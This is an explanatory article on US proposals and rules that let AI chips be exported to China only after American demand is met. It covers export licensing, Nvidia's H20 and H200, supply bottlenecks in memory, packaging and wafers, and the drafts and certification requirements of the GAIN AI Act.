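# Selling AI Chips Abroad Only After Domestic Demand Is Met: Proposals, Rules and Objections

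## What does it mean to sell AI chips abroad only after domestic demand is met?

A supply-priority rule lets a company sell goods abroad only after it has served buyers at home. Since 2025, members of the US Congress and the Commerce Department have written several such rules for artificial intelligence (AI) chips, mostly with China in mind. Supporters offer them as a compromise between banning sales of advanced chips to China and letting chipmakers sell to any buyer. The Commerce Department's version took effect in January 2026.

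### The chips and who buys them

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Training an AI model consists mostly of this arithmetic, and so does running the trained model (inference). The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games. A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so makers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. Large models also need thousands of chips working together, so the links between chips matter too.

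Nvidia leads the AI chip market, ahead of AMD. Both are American companies that design chips and leave the manufacturing to others, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, a "foundry" that makes chips to its customers' designs. The number of AI chips that reach buyers in a given quarter therefore depends on foundry capacity and on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The largest buyers run data centers. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta as the top data center operators worldwide. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek want the same chips.

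Three Nvidia products dominate the policy debate. The H20 is a Hopper-generation chip that Nvidia weakened for China, the H200 is a much stronger chip of the same generation, and Blackwell is the next generation.

US rules rank chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP): operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on. Nvidia lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data, and TPP leaves the shortcut out. Halving the figure gives 1,979, and so:

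1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 bits ≈ 15,800 TPP

The 16-bit figures lead to the same answer, because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long.

### How an export license works

An export license is government permission to send a controlled item to a given foreign buyer. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and whether an exporter needs a license depends on the reason for the control and on the destination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The US government can also control chips that have never been in the United States, because the law covers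 foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of US content, and a separate BIS rule covers some chips that foreign factories make with US technology.

An exporter's chances depend heavily on the policy officials use to review its application. Under a presumption of denial, they approve only for an exceptional reason. Some lawyers describe this as an effective bar, according to the Congressional Research Service, although BIS made clear in October 2023 that officials may still consider and approve individual applications. Under case-by-case review, there is no default answer. BIS and the other agencies that examine the application judge it on its merits, and they can still refuse. Moving a chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review gives exporters a better chance of selling it to China but does not guarantee approval.

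Supply-priority rules add a condition to this licensing process. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), an exporter that neither certifies the supply conditions nor commits to certify them before shipping still faces the presumption of denial.

### US chip controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The first broad export controls came in October 2022, under President Joe Biden, and covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which complied with the limits by running the links between chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

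BIS closed the gap a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule introduced TPP to replace an earlier measure, according to a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie. A legal summary on Mondaq gives the main threshold as a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of what the H200 delivers. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that BIS also extended the presumption of denial to Macau and to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo. Nvidia responded the next month with the H20, which had fewer processing cores but kept fast memory and suited inference well.

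The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. The rule would have divided countries into three tiers: 18 partners exempt from licensing, most others subject to a cap on total computing power, and a last group, including China and Russia, whose license applications would presumptively be denied. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

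The administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August BIS approved the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. By then the obstacle to sales was the Chinese government, which raised security concerns and told companies to stop buying the H20.

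On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far stronger H200 to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25 percent share. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) first reported the decision. The government collects its share as an import tariff when chips from Taiwan enter the United States for testing on their way to China. The rule of January 15, 2026 moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second to case-by-case review, subject to supply and security conditions. The H200 is below both limits, at about 15,800 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second.

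The next large change concerned data centers outside China. Chinese companies can rent time over the internet on chips in Malaysia or Singapore instead of owning them. In May 2026, BIS had reminded exporters that they need a license to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever it operates. BIS then addressed renting in the interim final rule it filed on November 16, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters anywhere have needed a license for advanced chips since November 19 if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. By the calculation above, that is about 760 H200s. Linked data centers count as one, and a data center that already served such customers above the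 threshold has 90 days to get a license.

The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the administration sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to someone else. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced the rule but, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described it as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The stated aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips.

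None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists depends on whether American buyers have the chips they want. The changes are still relevant to giving American buyers priority, because a condition that counts only shipments to China leaves out chips that a Malaysian company buys and rents to a Chinese company.

In the same week, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026; Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

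### The compromise

Albergotti described the H200 decision as a search for middle ground between people who oppose exporting any advanced AI chip to China and people who fear that restrictions hand the Chinese market to competitors such as Huawei. A supply-priority rule is another attempt at that middle ground, since it lets exporters sell abroad but gives domestic buyers first claim on the chips.

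Suppose a chipmaker can get 10,000 chips made this quarter, and American customers have ordered 8,000 and Chinese customers 5,000. If sales to China are banned, the company fills the 8,000 American orders and has to find another use for the rest of its capacity. If sales are unrestricted, it divides the 10,000 chips as it likes, and some American customers may have to wait. Under a supply-priority rule, it fills the 8,000 American orders first and sells the remaining 2,000 chips to Chinese customers.

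If American orders rise to 12,000, no chips go to China and the rule has the same effect as a ban. If American orders fall to 4,000, the Chinese customers get all 5,000 chips and the rule has the same effect as free trade. The same rule can therefore be strict or loose, depending on how scarce chips are.

Exporters give up the freedom to choose their customers, and they can no longer promise a Chinese buyer a firm delivery date. For Nvidia, a US law that puts Chinese customers last also conflicts with the kind of demands China makes when it approves mergers. When China's market regulator cleared Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs. Such merger terms can also require equal treatment of Chinese and foreign customers, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2025, the regulator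 announced that Nvidia had broken its terms.

Opponents of chip sales arguably give up more under such a rule, because it lets advanced chips reach China whenever Americans have enough. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told a Senate subcommittee that without the Biden-era controls the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. Someone who reasons this way would see no reason to sell a chip to a Chinese laboratory just because no American is waiting for it. In return, opponents get a limit that they would not have under free sales, since China receives only the chips left over.

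### Five forms of the condition

"Domestic buyers first" can mean several things in law. The US texts contain five versions:

1. A right of first refusal obliges the seller to offer its chips to American buyers before it completes a foreign sale, as the GAIN AI Act, a bill of 2025, would have done.
2. A no-backlog certification is a formal statement by the seller that the foreign sale leaves no American orders waiting, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the demands of the Senate's 2025 text.
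3. A ban on diverting production stops the seller from making export chips with foundry capacity that would otherwise have served American users, a condition that the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote into the January 2026 rule.
4. A ratio limits foreign shipments to a fixed share of domestic ones, and the January 2026 rule sets that share at 50 percent.
5. An official finding on supply takes the judgment away from the seller and makes government officials certify that an export does not harm American supply, as the AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026 would require before each license.

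These forms protect different customers. If a seller with 10,000 chips and 12,000 American orders were bound only by a 50 percent ratio, it could comply by shipping 6,700 chips to Americans and 3,300 to China, leaving 5,300 American orders unfilled. A right of first refusal would prevent that, but it does little for an American customer who is waiting for Blackwell chips and has no use for H200s. If the two chips compete for the same factory lines, that customer needs the ban on diverting production.

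The US texts give priority to American buyers and not to companies in countries such as Germany or Japan, although commentators sometimes speak of meeting "Western" demand first. The texts also differ on which buyers count as American. The 2025 Senate text gave the right of first refusal to US persons, a category based on who the buyer is, whereas the January 2026 rule protects customers in the United States who will use the chips there. An American cloud company fitting out a data center in Norway could qualify under the Senate text but not under the rule now in force.

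## Do chips made for export take supply away from domestic buyers?

A supply-priority rule helps domestic buyers only if foreign sales would otherwise have left them with fewer chips. That was probably true of most newly made AI chips in 2025 and 2026, because a Hopper chip for China and a Blackwell chip for Texas use much of the same scarce memory and manufacturing capacity. The argument is much weaker for chips that Nvidia already had in storage.

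### The argument over the H20

The dispute became public in the fall of 2025, while the Senate was considering the GAIN AI Act and Nvidia was trying to sell the H20 to China. In Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argued that exports do take supply away from domestic buyers. He said that customers have wanted many more Nvidia chips than TSMC could make since 2022, so every chip Nvidia would have sold to China without export controls "would have come at the expense of customers elsewhere", especially in the United States.

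The claim that exports take chips from domestic buyers relies on two assumptions. Output must be roughly fixed in the short run, so that an extra order does not lead to an extra chip, and other customers must be waiting to buy any chips China does not get. If both hold, a sale to China changes only who receives the chip. Even then, the customer who misses out may not be American, since the next in line could be in Japan or Germany.

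Nvidia said on X that "selling H20 has no impact on our ability to supply other Nvidia products." Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had seemed to confirm on an earnings call that the H100 and H200 were sold out, but Nvidia qualified the remark by distinguishing chip sales from cloud rentals.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, likewise argued that when a cloud company has no GPUs left to rent, that does not show that Nvidia is unable to sell it more. He added that waits of several months may be normal for advanced hardware.

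For Hopper chips, the sales figures support Triolo. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, collected them in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Typical rental prices for an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 at the end of 2025. Over roughly the same period, recorded sales of new H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Renters were still competing for Hopper chips, but cloud companies had stopped buying them and moved on to Blackwell, for which Nvidia had a reported backlog of 3.6 million.

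There could be a shortage of Blackwells and a surplus of Hoppers at the same time. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, who supported the bill, told Transformer that making Hoppers reduces the supply of Blackwells. The chips for China use the same components and come from the same factories as Blackwells, so Nvidia could in theory make Blackwells instead.

### Where production gets stuck

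TSMC makes the processor by printing many copies of it on a silicon wafer and cutting the wafer into pieces called dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC or a contractor then mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of wiring, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The packaged chip still needs testing, a circuit board, a server and a data center with enough electricity. The scarcest step limits the output of the whole chain, so a company that cannot get enough memory cannot raise output by using spare wafers.

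The research group Epoch AI has made the most systematic public estimates of which step that is. It first estimates how many chips of each type were made for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon each quarter, adjusting for manufacturing delays and unsold stock. It then multiplies those numbers by the wafers, packaging and memory that each chip needs, and compares the result with an estimate of total supply. Because both figures are estimates, the broad pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

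According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main limit from late 2024 to early 2025, when the four companies used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the main limit. By the second half of 2025, the four were consuming almost all the HBM in the world. Epoch AI estimates that over all of 2025 they took more than 90 percent of both CoWoS and HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies. Most advanced wafers went into phones, computers and other products. An AI chip designer that wanted more wafers could therefore outbid a phone company, but there were few buyers outside the four to outbid for HBM.

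China's part in the memory shortage gives Allen some support. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new US controls closed that market. Within a year, American designers were buying nearly all the available HBM. Epoch AI attributes the shift to both the loss of Chinese demand and the rapid growth of American demand. The shift is roughly what one would expect if other customers were waiting.

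In 2026 the shortage spread to memory. All three memory makers had sold their HBM output for the year in advance, IFP reports, and Micron expected to meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, which relies on the market research firm TrendForce, puts the shortfall in CoWoS packaging at about 20 percent early in the year and projects that it will fall to about 10 percent by the end, with HBM becoming the main limit. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, still described packaging as in short supply in September, along with TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* adds that the wait for packaging equipment had reached eight months.

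Wafer supply limits chip production much more than it did in 2025. Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, moves to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, as do the latest Google and Amazon chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for this process was three times capacity. A year later, TSMC still had no wafers to spare. *'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026) describes Wei telling customers this and blaming the makers of chipmaking tools. AI chip companies also have less capacity left to gain by outbidding phone companies. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI will use about 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

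Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, has said that optical parts and circuit boards also limit supply, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*. Nvidia has begun to pay for its suppliers' expansion. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals with six companies for chip testing, packaging and the substrates beneath the chips, with the new capacity due in 2027 and 2028.

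Memory is therefore probably still in the shortest supply in late 2026, followed closely by 3-nanometer wafers, though the order may differ by company. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

Good data on how long American customers wait for chips is harder to find. The usual substitute is Nvidia's account of its orders. In October 2025 the company reported $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin orders for 2025 and 2026, and in March 2026 Huang expected to sell at least $1 trillion worth through 2027 and still fall short of demand. Huang had an incentive to stress demand, and a backlog measured in dollars also grows when a company sells more. But the suppliers described the same shortage, and IFP reports that some of TSMC's customers offered double the normal price. By June 2026 the shortages were affecting other businesses' access to GPUs and the price of cloud computing,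 according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026).

Supply has still grown. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110 percent in a year. Its commitments to suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. Allen's first assumption, that output is fixed, can therefore apply only to the next few quarters. Over several years, a customer who orders early enough and pays in advance can lead a supplier to build capacity it otherwise wouldn't.

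### Stock, shared bottlenecks and idle lines

Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. TSMC had already used the wafers for these chips and memory makers had already delivered the memory stacks, so exporting the chips could not reduce Blackwell output. American customers would lose supply only if they wanted H200s.

IFP, which is generally critical of the exports, found only weak public evidence that any of them took chips from American buyers at current prices. It left the question open because prices vary so much. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per H200, against $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets, while some large customers could get the chip for as little as $17,000 to $19,000. IFP counts an export as a diversion if even one American customer would have bought at the price offered to China. This test is very strict and gives little indication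 of how many chips Americans would lose.

Around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Refusing to let those chips into China would not give American companies any more Blackwells. If making the H200s displaced other chips, that happened months earlier, when Nvidia assigned memory and wafers to them. A license condition that officials check only at export comes too late to prevent that displacement.

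Exports reduce domestic supply when **new chips share a bottleneck with domestic products**, and IFP judges that new H200s do. IFP considers the competition more direct with the B200, a Blackwell chip, than with Vera Rubin. The H200 and B200 use the same eight-layer stacks of HBM3e, a recent generation of HBM, so Nvidia can decide by itself to move stacks from one to the other. The H200 and Vera Rubin use different finished parts but many of the same machines. Suppliers would have to change their production plans to shift output between them, so the effect on American buyers would take longer to appear.

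Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, rejects the conclusion in CSIS's *Export Controls*. He points out that Vera Rubin has a 3-nanometer processor, HBM4 memory and a different kind of CoWoS, while the H200 has older versions of all three. He infers that Nvidia has no practical way to shift production between the two and can make both as demand requires.

Howell is right that the parts are not interchangeable, but the comparison leaves out Blackwell, which uses the same memory as the H200 and a process from the same family. It also understates how much the factories share. IFP notes that TSMC's neighboring processes have 85 to 90 percent of their tools in common. TSMC is also converting older lines to 3 nanometers. SK Hynix and Micron, which together hold close to 80 percent of the HBM market, make the memory dies for HBM3e and HBM4 on the same process. Nvidia reportedly moved TSMC capacity from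 the H200 to Vera Rubin in March 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it could not make such a switch. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell 2026) describes AI demand for HBM causing memory shortages across whole industries, so the supply chains can hardly be separate for memory.

But Howell's argument may get stronger with time. As American customers move from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, fewer of the chips they buy will need the same parts as the H200. The remaining competition will be over machines, which is slower.

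If a factory has equipment that no domestic product needs, an export order adds to world supply and takes nothing from domestic buyers. For an AI chip, this holds only if every scarce input is idle, including the memory. Spare packaging capacity alone is not enough. The American company Amkor does much of the packaging of H200s for China, which probably relieves pressure on TSMC's packaging lines, according to IFP's industry sources, but those chips still need HBM3e memory.

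Nvidia's statement about the H20 could have been accurate if the company meant chips in stock or chips from idle production lines. As a general claim about new H20s, it is doubtful for the reason McGrail gave. Nvidia also sold too few H20s to test the claim at scale, only about $50 million worth in the quarter when the argument took place, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's November 2025 earnings call.

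Exports can also raise prices for American buyers, even when those buyers still get their chips. When President Trump approved H200 sales to China, TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) observed that new Chinese buyers would compete directly with existing customers in a tight market. The firm's analysts thought Nvidia might be able to raise prices enough to cover the government's 25 percent share.

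### What else could the memory in 100,000 H200s make?

Suppose that HBM is the only scarce input and that memory makers cannot produce any more of it. Each H200 has six stacks, so 100,000 of them use 600,000 stacks. A B200 has eight stacks of the same kind:

600,000 stacks ÷ 8 stacks per B200 = 75,000 B200s

An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. IFP puts the B200 at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, again without sparsity, which makes 36,000 TPP. The two uses of the memory then compare as follows:

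100,000 H200s × 15,800 TPP = 1.58 billion TPP

75,000 B200s × 36,000 TPP = 2.70 billion TPP

The B200s deliver about 1.7 times as much computing power, so IFP claims that the United States loses more than China gains from each H200 export. IFP puts the loss higher for some other American chips, at nearly 2 times China's gain for Amazon's Trainium3 and close to 2.6 times for Microsoft's Maia 200.

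The answer depends on which input is scarce. A B200 has about 2.27 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H200, so building B200s yields more computation from a scarce input as long as each one uses less than 2.27 times as much of it. B200s meet that condition for memory, since each uses eight memory stacks to the H200's six, or 1.33 times as many.

A B200 uses about twice as much wafer area as an H200, because Nvidia builds it from two logic dies, each about as large as the H200's single die. The wafers used for 100,000 H200s would make about 50,000 B200s, if the share of faulty dies is the same. Those B200s would have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 1.8 billion, only slightly more than that of the H200s.

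A B200 package carries two logic dies and eight memory stacks, compared with one die and six stacks in an H200. If the packaging a chip needs grows in proportion to what it carries, a B200 should need between 1.33 and 2 times as much packaging as an H200.

| Scarce input | B200s that could replace 100,000 H200s | Total TPP of the B200s | Compared with the H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 75,000 | 2.7 billion | 1.7 times |
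| Packaging | 50,000 to 75,000 | 1.8 to 2.7 billion | 1.1 to 1.7 times |
| Wafers | about 50,000 | 1.8 billion | 1.1 times |

The packaging row is the least certain because the B200 uses a newer kind of CoWoS, which shares only some equipment with the H200's. If each B200 took up more than 2.27 times as much scarce packaging capacity as each H200, using that capacity for H200s would yield more total TPP.

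The comparison also depends on which Blackwell chip is used. The later B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM3e, against the H200's 141, according to Epoch AI. The memory in 100,000 H200s would therefore supply about 49,000 B300s, once the memory makers had changed the height of the stacks. Even if a B300 were no faster than a B200, those chips would provide about 1.8 billion TPP, still slightly more than the H200s.

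IFP presents its numbers as the maximum possible trade-off, and the actual one is likely to be smaller for two reasons. Memory makers may be able to produce some extra stacks for a Chinese order, and some of the displaced B200s would have gone to customers outside the United States. IFP estimates that about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If the displaced chips followed the same pattern, Americans would lose about 56,000 B200s, or 2.0 billion TPP, and the ratio of American losses to Chinese gains would fall from 1.7 to 1.3. Americans lose more computation than China gains only if at least 59 percent of the memory would otherwise have gone into B200s for American use.

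When wafer supply is the limit, making chips for export may take supply from companies outside AI. IFP notes that if Nvidia books additional TSMC wafers for H200s, the customer that goes without could be Google or Amazon, but it could also be Apple, in which case phone buyers would be harmed.

TPP is also a measure of peak arithmetic, while some AI work, especially running a finished model for many users, depends more on the amount and speed of the chips' memory. The 600,000 stacks hold the same amount of data in either chip, so the B200s' advantage for that kind of work may be less than 1.7-fold.

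How much American buyers lose depends mostly on how many chips are exported. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites an IFP estimate that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year without restrictions. At the rate above, 2 million new H200s would use the memory for 1.5 million B200s, which is about 40 percent of the reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells. Actual sales have been far smaller. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2 percent of its data center revenue. At $27,000 each, that would be about 90,000 chips. They would have displaced at most 67,000 B200s, and fewer if many of the exported chips came from old stock.

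### Is electricity the real limit?

An American company that lacks the power or data center space to run more chips loses nothing when those chips go to China. The 75,000 B200s in the example would draw about 75 megawatts at Nvidia's rating of 1,000 watts each, not counting cooling and networking. If American buyers as a group lacked the power or space, the premise of supply-priority rules, that exports take chips away from domestic buyers, would be false even if every HBM stack in the world were already sold.

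On its November 2025 earnings call, Nvidia named power as a constraint, along with financing, memory and foundry capacity, according to VectorShift. Power clearly matters to some buyers, but it does not seem to have been the main limit for American buyers as a group. If it had been, they should have postponed chip orders, and the pressure on memory and wafers should have eased. Instead, the suppliers remained sold out through 2026. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that customer demand still exceeded its supply, which IFP takes to mean the supply of chips in Microsoft's cloud.

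A power shortage would also affect Hopper and Blackwell chips differently. Nvidia rates the H200, a Hopper chip, at up to 700 watts, which works out to about 23 TPP per watt, against 36 for the B200, a Blackwell chip. A company with a fixed supply of electricity therefore gets about 1.6 times as much computation by filling its data center with B200s. Scarce power makes American buyers want H200s less, so exporting old stock harms them even less. But it also makes B200s more attractive to them, at least until their data centers are full, and exports that use up memory needed for B200s would still hurt them.

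The clearest sign that power had become the main limit would be new chips piling up unsold at Nvidia or uninstalled at its American customers. For now, Nvidia's forecast suggests otherwise. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion, up from $115.8 billion, in the quarter after October 2026, which is unusually long. The forecast assumes no sales of data center processors to China, according to secwatch.observer. But Nvidia records revenue when it sells the chips, so customers could still be storing them until a data center is ready.

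## What would the GAIN AI Act have required, and why was it dropped?

The GAIN AI Act would have required any company seeking to sell advanced AI chips to China to first offer them to American buyers, and then certify that no American order for the same or a comparable chip was unfilled. The Senate passed a version in October 2025 as part of the NDAA, the annual defense bill. Congress left it out of the final bill in December, after Nvidia, the semiconductor industry's trade association and the White House's AI adviser worked against it.

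The Act would also have stopped some exports that don't take chips away from Americans. Read literally, its last version could have kept Nvidia from exporting the H200s it already had in storage, even though those sales would not have left fewer chips for Blackwell customers.

### One name, several texts

The sponsors rewrote the Act several times in about nine weeks, and some of the main objections apply to only one draft.

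Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, submitted the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) as an amendment to the defense bill on September 2, 2025. It lays out the whole procedure in about a page. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), offered by Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, has nearly the same wording.

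The Senate's version of the GAIN AI Act was part of a replacement text for the entire defense bill. Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, sponsored the replacement text, which the Senate adopted by unanimous consent on October 9, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 3748 to Senate Bill 2296* (2025). The Senate then passed the defense bill by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Neither vote was on the GAIN AI Act alone, so the 77 votes are weak evidence of how many senators wanted it.

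Two bills followed. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced H.R. 5885, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), on October 31. Banks introduced S. 3150 on November 6. AIP's *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act* (2025) reports that it had two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) names them as Tom Cotton, David McCormick, Warren, Chris Coons and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader.

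### An order for 10,000 chips

Suppose a chipmaker agrees to sell 10,000 H20s to a Chinese cloud company for a hypothetical $12,000 each. Under the September amendment, the chipmaker's duties begin once it decides to make the sale.

The seller would first have had to publish a notice, visible to American buyers, giving the terms of the planned sale, including the price and the number of chips. BIS would have had to set up an online portal where sellers could post these notices and Americans could respond.

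American buyers then have at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms. If a university asks for 500, a startup for 1,500 and an American cloud company for 4,000, the chipmaker has to put all three ahead of the Chinese customer, which leaves 4,000 chips for export. An American buyer who offers only $9,000 a chip gets no priority, because the request has to match the terms in the notice.

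If Americans ask for 12,000 chips, China gets none and some of the Americans get fewer than they asked for. The September amendment left BIS to write procedures for handling competing requests, but those procedures had to allow small requests to be combined to match the full order. Under the two later bills, officials could not choose one American buyer over another, so the seller would presumably have made that choice.

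For the remaining 4,000 chips, the chipmaker applies to BIS for an export license and attaches its certifications. If it does not submit them, BIS must deny the application. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chip industry's trade group, called this a presumption of denial in its letter to congressional leaders (Neuffer, 2025). The amendment was stricter, because officials can make exceptions to a presumption and the amendment allowed none.

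The Act set conditions for applying but would not have obliged BIS to approve a complete application. Officials would still have reviewed the sale under their usual licensing policy. Moolenaar's amendment included a clause clarifying that it would not loosen any existing license requirement.

S. 3150 adds a second waiting period. American buyers have 15 business days to ask for the chips, and each one then has another 15 to take "material steps" toward completing the purchase. In the example, the startup needs $18 million for its 1,500 chips. If it cannot raise the money and does nothing before the second deadline, it loses its priority, and the chipmaker can apply to export 5,500 chips instead of 4,000. By then, the chipmaker may have waited six weeks, and BIS has not yet started its review.

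H.R. 5885 has almost the same schedule, but its first period is 15 days rather than 15 business days. Both bills would also have required BIS to say when a seller could go ahead despite an American request made in bad faith. Without such a rule, a competitor or an opponent of exports could hold up a sale by requesting chips it did not intend to buy.

### The certifications

Mondaq lists four certifications in the version the Senate passed. The seller would have had to certify that Americans had the right of first refusal, that the export would not add to an American backlog, that foreign customers were not getting better terms, and that the chips would not help foreign companies compete with American ones outside their home market.

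Under a right of first refusal, the seller certifies that it followed the notice and response procedure and gave preference to the Americans who responded. This might have changed little for the H20, since an American company waiting for Blackwells would not necessarily want one. Neuffer, the SIA's president, similarly said that some of the chips covered by the Act had limited demand in the United States. When no American responds, the procedure delays the sale by three weeks and adds some paperwork.

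The backlog certification would have been much harder to make. The September amendment would have required the seller to certify that it had no backlog of American requests for the chip or a comparable one, and that it could not foresee the export causing a backlog or reducing the production capacity available to American customers.

If an American laboratory ordered 200 H20s in the spring and is still waiting for them in the fall, the chipmaker cannot truthfully certify that it has no backlog. An unfilled order of any size counts, so the chipmaker cannot export any of the 4,000 chips until it has dealt with the laboratory's order.

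The September amendment did not define a backlog. Neuffer objected that the ordinary time it takes to make a chip might count as one, because manufacturers produce many chips to order. The later bills largely deal with this objection. Under them, a request counts only if the seller cannot fill it within "commercially standard" lead times and the buyer has documented it with a purchase order, a contract or something similar that states the quantity, price and delivery time.

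That definition creates a different problem in a shortage, when lead times get longer. If every customer waits nine months for a chip, a seller could argue that nine months is now the commercial standard and that it has no backlog. The certification would then become easier to make as American buyers waited longer. BIS could have prevented this by measuring lead times against a normal year, but neither bill required it to.

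The meaning of "comparable" matters even more. S. 3150 extends the backlog test to comparable chips that use a "substantially similar production process, infrastructure, or supply." This wording addresses the competition for memory and factory capacity between chips for China and chips for American customers. Because the H200 and B200 use the same memory, a backlog of B200s could plausibly have stopped exports of H200s. If BIS had counted even a small part of the reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells, Nvidia could not have signed the certification, and the Act would in effect have banned its sales to China.

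The ban would also have covered chips already in stock. The seller would have had to certify that it had no current backlog for a comparable chip, even if the export was unrelated to that backlog. If Americans were waiting for Blackwells, Nvidia could have been unable to export its stored H200s even if no American wanted to buy them. The certification about future effects was better targeted, since it concerned whether producing and exporting the chip would result in a backlog or a loss of capacity.

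S. 3150 and H.R. 5885 limit that forecast to 12 months after the export and to what the seller can reasonably foresee from information it has, including what it tells its investors. Executives often tell investors that demand is higher than supply, as Jensen Huang did in March 2026. Under either bill, BIS could have used such a statement as evidence against the company's certification.

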